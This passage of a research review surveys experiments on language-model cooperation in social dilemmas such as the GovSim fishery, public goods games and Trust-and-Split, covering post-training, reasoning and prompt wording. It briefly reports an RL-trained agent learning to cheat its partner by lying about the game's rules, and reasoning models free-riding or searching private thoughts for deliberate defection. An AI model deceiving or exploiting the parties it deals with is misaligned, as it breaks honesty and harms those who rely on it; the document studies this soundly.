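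Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both respond strongly to their partners. Opus cooperated in 93% of rounds after a partner had cooperated and 5% after a partner had defected, compared with 69% and 5% for Haiku. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. If both models had kept their response rates and met partners who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first and Haiku in about 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of the published 32. This correction may be too large, because some scripted partners copy the model's last move, so the cooperation a model receives depends partly on its own behavior.

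Differences in opponents cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's score. After a partner cooperated, it cooperated only 2% of the time, while GPT-4o Mini, tested the same way, cooperated 67% of the time. Affonso also randomised the option labels and their order, which rules out a simple preference for the first option. Developers' choices seem to produce models that play very differently.

It is harder to say which choices matter. Outsiders can't see the data, rewards or order of training behind most of these models, and Affonso acknowledges that the observations can't establish the cause. The 25 models also include no base models, so the study can't show that the divergence arose in post-training. The base models in *Coopshift* already differed widely from one another.

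The best evidence for a disposition in Affonso's data comes from the final round. The prompt states the number of rounds, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54% cooperation in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1 went from 47% to 1.5%. Opus 4.6 stayed at 57%. A calculation about future rewards would not produce this last-round cooperation, although Opus may have failed to apply the reasoning about last rounds. Opus's cooperation also depends heavily on its partner. Its response rates, used in the formula above, imply that two copies would start at full cooperation and eventually settle at 38%.

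### How to isolate a training stage

Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by doing the post-training themselves. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from three base models and trained each in five ways. One used only supervised fine-tuning, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

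Liu, Xu and colleagues studied survey opinions, but their design would also suit a study of cooperation. They trained models on questions that divide two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They usually kept the mix balanced before the final stage, so that the model entered it with little preference for either group's answers. They could then attribute any later preference to the final training method and its data.

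On questions covered in training, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Paths ending in GRPO exaggerated it least, and DPO followed by GRPO gave a weaker lean than GRPO followed by DPO. The choice of path mattered more than the choice of base model. The lean also spread to questions outside the training data, but was weaker there.

Liu, Xu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that a model already had. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix removed them from all eleven starting checkpoints, while DPO on a balanced mix left them almost unchanged. If cooperation works the same way, this might explain why DPO barely changed restraint in the resource game in *Coopshift*. But Zephyr's contributions rose 35 points under DPO, so the pattern may not hold generally.

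The equivalent experiment for restraint would take one base model, put copies of it through each training path using fishing decisions with different shares of moderate and excessive catches, and test all the copies in the same simulated lake. It would also need to test them on games outside the training data, because a model that had only learned to name a small catch would pass the fishing test.

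### Training models to cooperate

The post-training in *Coopshift* aimed at other things. What happens when developers reward a model for its results in a game with another player?

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained models from several families on three two-player games. They used multi-agent GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method in which each agent learns to raise its own total. The agents became greedy in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out somewhat willing to cooperate and earned more than two constant defectors would. Reinforcement learning removed that willingness, and the models lost their advantage as training went on.

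Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how training assigns credit for a move. An advantage, written A, measures how much better a player did from that round onward than in other plays of the same game with the same random conditions. Ordinary training strengthens moves with a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

credit(t) = A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) × A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k.

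A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ is its partner's. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. Suppose a move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with β and γ set to 1 for simplicity. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +1, the credit is −1 + 3 = 2, and training makes the move more likely. If they add up to −1, the credit is −1 − 3 = −4, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent.

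Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way eight times per game. In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. After exchanging messages, both propose how many coins to keep. The pair earns the most, an average of 50 points per player per round, if both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins. For comparison, they also trained greedy agents with ordinary GRPO, and cooperators whose reward was the two players' combined points.

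| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The cooperators come closest to having a prosocial disposition, and they do best with each other, but they lose badly to a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earn less with each other than the cooperators do, but they are better protected against a greedy partner, earning only slightly less than it does. They also take more than their share from a cooperator. In a second splitting game, without messages, they earned 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 103. Agents that treat generous partners this way have learned to reciprocate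 for the sake of their own score, not out of a wish to benefit the group.

The Advantage Alignment agent is hard to exploit, however. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a fixed version of it, the new agent learned to cooperate. A new agent trained in the same way against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to cheat, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

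The method isn't yet dependable. About two in eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and without the added term, every run did. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down and produced malformed text. Piche and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same game, so their results don't show whether reciprocity learned in a coin game would carry over to a fishing game.

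Developers can also train a preference from examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of decisions generated from a formula for what an agent values. A "rational" version valued only its own payoff, while a "moral" version gave a moral term a weight of 0.5. The two behaved quite differently in three games, but both sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player. *The Memory Curse* offers better evidence of transfer, because fine-tuning Mistral-7B on one game raised its cooperation in three others.

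A renewable commons would be a harder test of either approach. *Social Priors* puts models fine-tuned to be prosocial or antisocial into GovSim. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) also adapts GovSim, but does no training. It varies the game, its moral framing, the opponent's behaviour and whether survival is at stake, which gives 32 combinations. Running fine-tuned models through those combinations would show whether a trained preference persists when the opponent becomes greedy or the framing changes.

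Reciprocity in particular could deplete a shared lake faster. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator and a greedy agent together earn 68 points per round, while an Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy one earn 56, so retaliation protects the agent but lowers the total. In GovSim, an agent that retaliates by catching more takes fish from everyone. When one of five fishers takes 20 tons from a full lake and the others take 10 each, the lake regrows to 80 tons and lasts until month four if everyone then keeps to 10. If the other four retaliate by taking 20 each while the first fisher returns to 10, the five ask for 90 tons and empty the lake in month two.

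## Does more reasoning protect the resource or exhaust it?

In GovSim's fishery, models that predict the stock better tend to sustain it for longer. In public goods games, where players pay into a common pot, models trained to reason at length often pay in less than ordinary models do. These findings seem to conflict partly because they measure reasoning in different ways. The fishery result concerns how well a model calculates. Most of the public goods results compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one that was trained differently, so the two models differ in more than reasoning. A selfish player who thinks carefully may also decide to conserve the fish but pay little into the pot.

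### Prediction and survival in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 problems each and compared the scores with how long each model's groups had sustained the resource. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in survival time that a straight line through the scores accounts for.

| What the model had to do | R² |
|---|---|
| Work out how the stock changes | 0.69 |
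| Choose a sustainable catch on its own | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming everyone takes the same | 0.76 |
| Calculate the limit after forming its own belief about the others | 0.82 |

In their introduction, Piatti and colleagues also give a correlation of 0.83 between forming beliefs about others and survival time. Both this figure and the table's R² of 0.82 indicate a strong link, but they don't quite match. R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.83 corresponds to an R² of 0.69, and an R² of 0.82 to a correlation of about 0.91.

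It may still be less precise than it looks. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight lasted less than two months on average, and the other five lasted between about four and nine. A straight line through two clusters like these fits well even if skill explains little of the difference between models in the same cluster. The test with the best fit is also the one most like the game, since the model has to name a catch in both. A model that habitually names a large number would fail at both, even if it could do the arithmetic.

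No model picked a sustainable catch in more than about 30% of the problems when choosing alone, yet GPT-4o's groups lasted the full year in over half their runs. Conversation probably accounts for part of this difference. When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse rose by 22%. With the chat, agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Only one agent has to calculate the limit correctly, because the others can adopt it.

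Most of this talk was practical. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the messages, and it classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as relational, a category that covers excuses and punishment. One of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 72, so the split is approximate.

### A missing number or a moral cue?

Piatti and colleagues stated the sustainable limit in a hint they added to the agents' memory. The hint draws on universalisation, an idea from moral philosophy which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

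Besides extending survival by about four months, the hint raised each agent's total catch by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points on average. These two gains are the same result on different scales, because an agent can sustainably catch at most 120 units in a year, and 29 is 24% of 120. The averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two combinations that had already reached the maximum survival time.

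Besides supplying a missing calculation, the hint may use the words "if everyone" to draw a model's attention to the other fishers, whom it might otherwise ignore. A model might also respect the stated limit per person because it seems like a fair share, even though the hint doesn't call overfishing wrong.

Later replications favour the explanation that models fail because they leave out a calculation. Silverio et al. found that reasoning strategies with explicit numerical guidance consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts. In the fishery runs by Curvo and colleagues, the large models sustained the stock with or without universalisation, while the smaller ones failed without it. The reasoning account predicts this result, but a model that already survives every run cannot improve on this measure.

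### Reasoning models in the fishery

van Erven et al. tested three models that they count among the newer reasoning models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and one of R1's distilled variants. All three improved on their baseline counterparts in GovSim, but at a higher computational cost. More generally, models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

The cost comes mostly from the extra text a reasoning model writes before each answer. A full year in GovSim involves 60 catches, plus the conversations and notes, so even a little extra reasoning per decision adds up.

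These results fit the idea that calculation protects the lake. But a reasoning model has usually had different post-training from its baseline counterpart, which could change its habits as well as its ability to calculate. Changing only the prompt avoids this problem. *Theory of Scene* does this by having agents classify their roles and the resource before they plan, but such a prompt also tells agents what to think about.

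### Free-riding in public goods games

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents played 15 rounds without talking to each other. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to pay into that group's pot. If an agent pays in c tokens, its group has N members and the members pay in C tokens altogether, it receives

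20 − c + 1.6 × C / N.

When all seven agents join the same group, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. An agent that contributes nothing therefore ends the round about 15 tokens better off than if it had contributed all 20, provided that nobody punishes it.

In one of the two groups, members could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish it by taking three away. If six members each spent one token on punishing a free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. A selfish agent that expected this punishment would contribute.

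| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to pay in 15 or more | Decisions to pay in 5 or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
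| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models did. The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini is large, but the two come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning. The smallest gap, between GPT-4o and o3-mini at high effort, is only about one token.

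o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. OpenAI lets users set how much this model reasons, and its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This comparison deserves more weight than the one between Llama and o1-mini because it keeps the model the same. However, it doesn't include a condition without reasoning, since even the low setting involves some.

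The average also combines large and small contributions, with few in between. At high effort, two thirds of decisions were to contribute 15 tokens or more, which no agent ever did at low effort, while another 30% were to contribute five or fewer. The agents also earned less as they contributed more. Average contributions of 12.6 tokens should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens per round, but they had 37, below the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so most of the missing tokens probably went on punishment, where the group loses four tokens for each one spent.

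The high-effort result may come from a single game. Its published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 105, the number of decisions seven agents make in 15 rounds, and its payoff per round is reported without a margin of error. The same is true of o1-preview. The rise in contributions with effort is therefore a reason to doubt that reasoning always reduces cooperation, but it is weak evidence that reasoning increases cooperation.

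### One decision, with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a simpler public goods game. Four players each decide once whether to contribute, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all four. Each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor, so a player who cares only about its own points should keep everything.

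GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado also had it work through a chain of sub-problems before answering. Its cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

The model stayed the same in these tests, but GPT-4o wrote the sub-problems itself. In one example, the final step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which gave the model a goal to pursue. The fall may therefore reflect how GPT-4o framed the problem as well as how much it reasoned.

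Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from four developers, with 100 trials per game. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of its money to give away.

| Ordinary version → reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
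| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Li and Shirado switched reasoning on within a single model only for Claude, which still contributed 93% of the time, so reasoning doesn't always cause a large fall. DeepSeek-V3 was already uncooperative without extended reasoning. The large falls for OpenAI's and Google's models could come from the reasoning, the training that produced it, or both. GPT-4o's cooperation also fell sharply when it worked through the chain of sub-problems, which shows that a large fall can happen without new training.

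### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four and ran each of the five possible mixes 100 times, with ten rounds per run. They told the models that future interactions were uncertain, but not that the game would repeat.

Groups of only GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by contributing less, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

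The models also influenced each other. In groups with two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50% because GPT-4o's contributions dropped over the game by more than o1's rose. A few agents that reason their way to free-riding can thus reduce cooperation among agents that don't, as a fisher who overharvests might lead others to do the same.

Something similar happened in GovSim when one agent had a greedier goal. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer that sought only its own profit and had not seen the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer began with a large catch and cut it after talking with the others, whereas Li and Shirado's players did not talk to each other.

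### Does restraint pay a selfish reasoner?

Reasoning may make models better at finding what benefits them, which would reconcile these results. They would then show restraint when they foresee that taking more will hurt them, and free-ride when most of the harm falls on others.

GovSim's arithmetic shows how close the two situations can be. Suppose five fishers each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, except that one takes 11 tons in the first month. The next six months start with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons of fish, and the lake is empty at the end of month seven. The shortfall doubles every month because the missing fish would have bred. The fisher who took the extra ton catches about 68 tons, compared with 120 if he had not taken it.

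Suppose the group notices the loss and repairs it by taking 48 tons instead of 50 in month two, so that the lake is full again by month three. If the five share the cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons, and the fisher who took the extra ton is 0.6 tons better off than if he had held back. For him, leaving a ton in the lake works exactly like paying into a pot that doubles the money and divides it among five people. It returns 0.4 for each unit given up, a little less than the 0.5 in Li and Shirado's game.

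A selfish fisher who reasons well should therefore hold back if he expects nobody to repair the damage, and take a little more if he trusts the others to repair it. More accurate beliefs about the other fishers could lead him to either choice.

Even when a stock regrows, restraint may not earn a player the most. In the commons game that Willis and colleagues used, four players who all hold back earn 40 points each over 20 rounds. If one always extracts intensively and the other three never respond, that player earns about 46 points and the others earn about 23 each. The stock falls gradually towards 44% of its maximum but doesn't collapse, so the intensive player keeps collecting a double share of what remains. More reasoning could make a selfish player less restrained here, unless it expected the others to retaliate. Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort throughout to save money,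 so their results can't be used to test this.

### Where the incentive explanation fails

The incentive explanation fits the broad pattern well. Reasoning models do better in GovSim, where overfishing usually hurts everyone within months. They contribute less in one-round games, where contributing always loses them points. However, several results fit it poorly.

The all-o1 groups, for example, earned less than a fifth as much as the all-GPT-4o groups over ten rounds. Agents that planned for a long game should at least have tried to establish mutual cooperation. The instructions never said that the game would repeat, so o1 may have reasoned correctly about a single round, but it didn't settle into cooperation even after seeing the game repeat. Liu and colleagues found a related problem in *The Memory Curse*, where writing out reasoning often made cooperation fall further as the record of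 past play grew.

Incentives don't easily explain o3-mini's behavior either, since its contributions rose with reasoning effort even though each token contributed cost the agent about 0.77 tokens. It might have reasoned that it would be punished for not contributing, and at higher effort it did punish more relative to rewarding. But the high-effort agents ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

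In *Draining the Energy Commons*, models exhausted a shared reserve even though sustaining it was in their own long-term interest. The study compared them with two calculated benchmarks, both of which sustain the reserve. In one, decisions are planned for the whole group. In the other, each agent maximises only its own electricity service, counting each round 95% as much as the one before.

The models did so only when demand was no higher than the most the reserve could renew in a round. When demand was 20% above that level, the models' requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum renewal, depending on the model family. By rounds five to seven, the reserve had dropped below the level at which it renews fastest. The models behaved like selfish planners who place less weight on the future.

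Knowing the limit is not enough to protect the resource either. Borah tested six models on the skills that SovSim requires and found that accuracy was only weakly related to survival when one agent held more power. The amount the leader took was much more strongly related, with a correlation of −0.93 with survival time. This correlation is partly mechanical, since a leader who takes nearly everything will empty the pool. But a king who left half the pool could take from a full one again next round, so even a selfish king does poorly by emptying it early, as GPT-4o-mini's kings did.

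*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) finds that capable models can also fail to cooperate when they would lose nothing by helping, so the immediate payoffs can't explain the failure. The researchers searched 8,807 private thoughts from eight models for signs of deliberate defection, such as using help as leverage or putting oneself first. They counted phrases like "wait for response" separately, since these might only describe a pending request.

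### Switching reasoning on in the same fishery

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning from that of training by running the same models in the same fishery with thinking switched on and off. Rehm did this in 2026, but only in a version where the lake could not feed everyone. The five agents each need 7 tons of fish a round to survive, 35 in total, but the lake's capacity shrinks until it can sustainably provide only 28. The agents can write and vote on laws in the form of short programs, including laws that remove members.

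More reasoning helped protect the resource by two measures. The first was the number of successful runs, meaning those that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving. With thinking off, one of 40 runs succeeded. With thinking on, 11 did. The second was the share of rounds in which the group caught more than the sustainable amount, which fell from 58% to 35% with thinking on.

But all 11 groups that succeeded did so by removing members, which Rehm's measure doesn't count as starvation. Across all runs, the average number of agents still alive in round 12 rose only from 0.45 to 0.82 out of five. With thinking on, the groups also passed about 11 laws per run instead of four and approved 87% of proposed catch limits instead of 33%. Much of the reduction in overfishing may therefore have come from rules and smaller groups, not from agents choosing to catch less.

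| Model | Successful runs, thinking off | Successful runs, thinking on | Average rounds, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7.0 → 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5.8 → 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 10.2 → 10.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11.0 → 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4.6 → 7.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5.4 → 9.4 |
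| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10.4 → 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10.4 → 2.8 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash did much worse with thinking on, and its runs lasted fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 probably doesn't offer a real comparison, because the service Rehm used for it didn't support extended reasoning. With five runs per setting, the differences between the other models could easily be chance, but the overall rise from one success to 11 is harder to attribute to chance.

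Rehm didn't turn thinking on in the version with enough fish for everyone. That version would be a more direct test of whether reasoning leads a model to hold back, because moderate catches alone would keep all five agents alive.

In a separate experiment on whether thinking makes models more selfish, Rehm asked models to vote on a fixed law that removed one named member, in 1,800 pairs of votes that differed only in whether thinking was on. Thinking lowered approval by 2 percentage points when there was plenty of fish, but raised it by 14 points when the lake could not feed everyone and removing a member would help the rest.

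The change was larger when the voter was the one to be removed. Thinking then turned 155 votes from no to yes and 44 from yes to no, compared with 97 and 80 when the law removed someone else. A model that reasoned only in its own interest should have become less willing to vote itself out. These were single votes on a hypothetical law, with no later rounds in which the voter would suffer the consequences, so they are weaker evidence than choices in a full game. But they suggest that models can use extra reasoning to work out what the group needs, even when it goes against their own interest.

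## How much does the wording of the test change the result?

The effect depends heavily on which words change. Paraphrasing the prompt shifted cooperation by about 2 percentage points in one experiment, while turning a description of the player into a bullet list shifted it by 75 points in another. Many of the large effects may also come partly from a change in the situation, because the new wording changed the agents' future, partners or stakes.

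### Telling agents what comes next

In the stationary resource game, models at every stage of training held back more when Liu and colleagues told them there was a 99% chance of another round than when told the round was the last. Each test was a single decision, and the payoffs and invented records of earlier play were the same under both prompts. The increase in restraint varied greatly across model lineages.

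| Stage | Average rise in restraint, in points | Standard deviation across lineages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 to 9.9 |
| SFT | 14.0 | 10.4 | 4 to 24 |
| Aligned | 25.1 | 20.6 | 6 to 44 |

The intervals are calculated as if the seven lineages were a random sample of models. The Aligned interval is so wide that 25 points is a poor estimate for any one model. The Aligned interval also contains most of the SFT interval.

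The rise could be sound strategic reasoning. Suppose a player gains G points by taking more once, and then loses L points in every later round because the others retaliate permanently. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, holding back pays when

δ × L / (1 − δ) ≥ G, or δ ≥ G / (G + L).

With this game's payoffs, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − (1 − θ)/h, where h is the high extraction and θ sets the temptation to take more. The required probability ranges from 36% to 93% across the settings in this test, so a 99% chance is enough in all of them. In a final round, a selfish player should always take more.

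The models may also have simply done what the prompt asked. Besides giving the 99% chance, the continuing prompt stated that actions would be visible in future rounds and told the model to maximise its long-run points. A model could treat "long-run" as a request for moderation without considering what its partners would do. Since post-training teaches models to follow instructions, this would also explain why the effect grows from Base to Aligned. Both explanations could be true, because a model could adopt the goal it was given and then work out how to achieve it.

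Results from the other games make purely strategic reasoning a less likely explanation. The public goods and donation games offer much the same long-run reason to cooperate, but the continuing prompt left average contributions almost unchanged and raised donations by only 3 points. In the Traveler's Dilemma, claims fell by 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, although players who expect to meet again have more reason to keep their claims high.

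Showing models past records also seemed to affect their contributions in the final round of a public goods game, when a selfish player should keep everything regardless of what happened before. It lowered contributions by an average of 16 points for SFT checkpoints and 12 for Aligned ones. Lineages differed so much that neither average is clearly different from zero, but individual models evidently react to the past even when no rounds remain.

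Varying the stated probability of another round would help to show whether a model is acting strategically or only responding to the wording. A strategic player could start holding back at a 60% chance of another round when h = 1.5 and θ = 0.4, but would need a 93% chance when h = 3 and θ = 0.8. A model that only responds to the wording would change its behaviour at about the same probability in both games. Liu and colleagues tested only a final round and a 99% chance of another round, so their data can't distinguish between the two.

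### A catch that is already filled in

A default is a choice that stands unless the player changes it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how defaults affect seven post-trained models in a game with fixed payoffs and only one round. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens in total, a player who takes x earns

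x × (2.3 − 0.025X).

The group earns most when the four players take 46 tokens in total (X = 46), with each taking 11.5 and earning about 13.2 points. At the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, each takes 18.4 tokens and earns about 8.5 points. If each takes 23 tokens, they all earn nothing.

The researchers added a line to the prompt that gave the model's extraction for the round, followed by one of four sentences. Every version left the model free to choose another number. They measured the effect as net pull:

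net pull = P(d when d is the default) − P(d when there is no default).

P(d) is the probability that the model answers with the number d. If a default of 18 tokens raises the probability that a model takes 18 from 10% to 80%, the net pull is 0.70. The researchers calculated the probabilities from the model's output scores, so they didn't need to sample many answers. They ran the same test in a second game, in which players pay into a pot that pays out only if it reaches 60 tokens.

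| What the sentence told the model | Average net pull, resource game | Average net pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected and it can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value is pre-filled and it may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value is shown by default and it can select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests the value and it should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

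The third sentence, which stresses the model's freedom most, had the weakest pull in both games. It weakened the pull of 11 tokens, which is close to the best choice for the group, and also of 26 tokens, which makes no sense as a recommendation for either the player or the group.

The default of 26 is the clearest test of whether a model follows the number it is given. The next table gives each model's average net pull in the resource game with the first, neutral sentence, and its probability of taking 26 tokens when 26 was the default. A dash marks a missing figure.

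| Model | Net pull, neutral | Takes 26, neutral | Takes 26, pre-filled | Takes 26, free choice | Takes 26, system suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 90% | 99% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.43 | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
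| GPT-5.1 | – | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

Qwen3.5 9B takes 26 tokens with a probability between 0% and 90%, depending on the sentence. GPT-5.1 takes 26 almost regardless of the sentence, and Llama almost never does. But when the default was 18, Llama took 18 tokens at least 99% of the time with three of the sentences and never with the free-choice one.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model, but their averages don't clearly support this. Average net pull in the resource game varies more across the six models with published figures (0.27 to 0.78) than across the four sentences (0.42 to 0.70). It is safer to conclude that the two interact, since the same sentence can have a large effect on one model and none on another.

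The results also depend on the game. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 often followed defaults when deciding how much to take, but almost never when deciding how much to contribute. Llama was more responsive to defaults when contributing. Defaults also had less effect when models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, so they might matter less in a game with two options, such as Liu and colleagues' resource game.

The models in this experiment had to answer with only a number, and the researchers turned reasoning off in the GPT models. An agent that writes out its reasoning might reject 26 tokens more often. Repetition could also weaken the effect. In an earlier experiment, a default changed how much people first took from a shared resource, but its influence faded over later rounds once the researchers removed the default.

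### Friends and enemies on the lake

Studies of a renewable commons also find large effects. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* keeps GovSim's fishery rules and the model fixed, and adds a few lines to the prompt that score how the fishers regard each other, from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The scores describe attitude (how much the fishers like each other), trust (how far they believe each other) or influence (how they respond to each other's proposals). Every fisher sees all the scores and is instructed to consider them in every decision.

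The researchers combined GovSim's measures into a score out of 100. Survival time, survival rate and avoiding overuse together make up three quarters of it. The table shows how much higher groups of three scored when all their relations were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81 | +81 | +82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68 | +39 | +78 |
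| Llama-3.3-70B | +37 | +37 | +38 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +25 | +50 | −21 |

GPT-4.1's groups can't have scored above 20 with negative relations, because groups with positive relations can score at most 100. Each difference compares five runs with five others. The intervals for Qwen's attitude and influence results include zero, but the other ten differences are clearly positive.

Telling a fisher that its neighbours are hostile changes the tone of the prompt, but it also gives the fisher a reason to expect them to overfish. Saving fish for next month then makes less sense, even for a patient, selfish player. The prompt also tells the fisher to act on its relations with its neighbours, so a model that follows instructions well should respond strongly. Either effect could produce an 80-point gap in a model with no general preference for cooperation or greed.

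Groups of three whose relations are described as neutral are more informative, because they have no stated reason to expect help or harm. They scored lower than groups whose prompts didn't mention relations in 11 of 12 comparisons, so a researcher who adds a neutral sentence to make a test fairer may change the result. Perhaps the models treat fishermen as somewhat friendly to each other unless the prompt rules that out.

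Stating positive relations between fishers did not reliably improve scores compared with leaving relations out. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen sometimes gained and sometimes lost. Llama's result depended on which fishers had a stated relation. Its score rose by 41 points over the version without relations when four positive influence relations were arranged in a chain, but by 0.3 points when they were arranged as a tree. Everyone could talk to everyone else in both versions.

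### The same instructions with less energy

*Draining the Energy Commons* does the reverse, keeping the prompt fixed and changing how fast the shared resource regrows. Its four agents each have a home battery and draw on a shared reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If S is the stored energy and K the capacity, the reserve regains

r × S × (1 − S/K)

each day. Regrowth peaks when the reserve is half full, at r × K/4. After using their own supplies, the agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve every night. The researchers set r so that peak regrowth was above, equal to or below this need.

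Each agent's goal is to keep its own electricity on, not to preserve the reserve. But the prompt includes a warning that heavy use can lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, including the agent. Each agent also sees how much energy the reserve will regain that day.

The reserve gap measures how far the stored energy falls below half full, averaged over 24 nights. A gap of 0 means the store never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night. The columns give peak daily regrowth.

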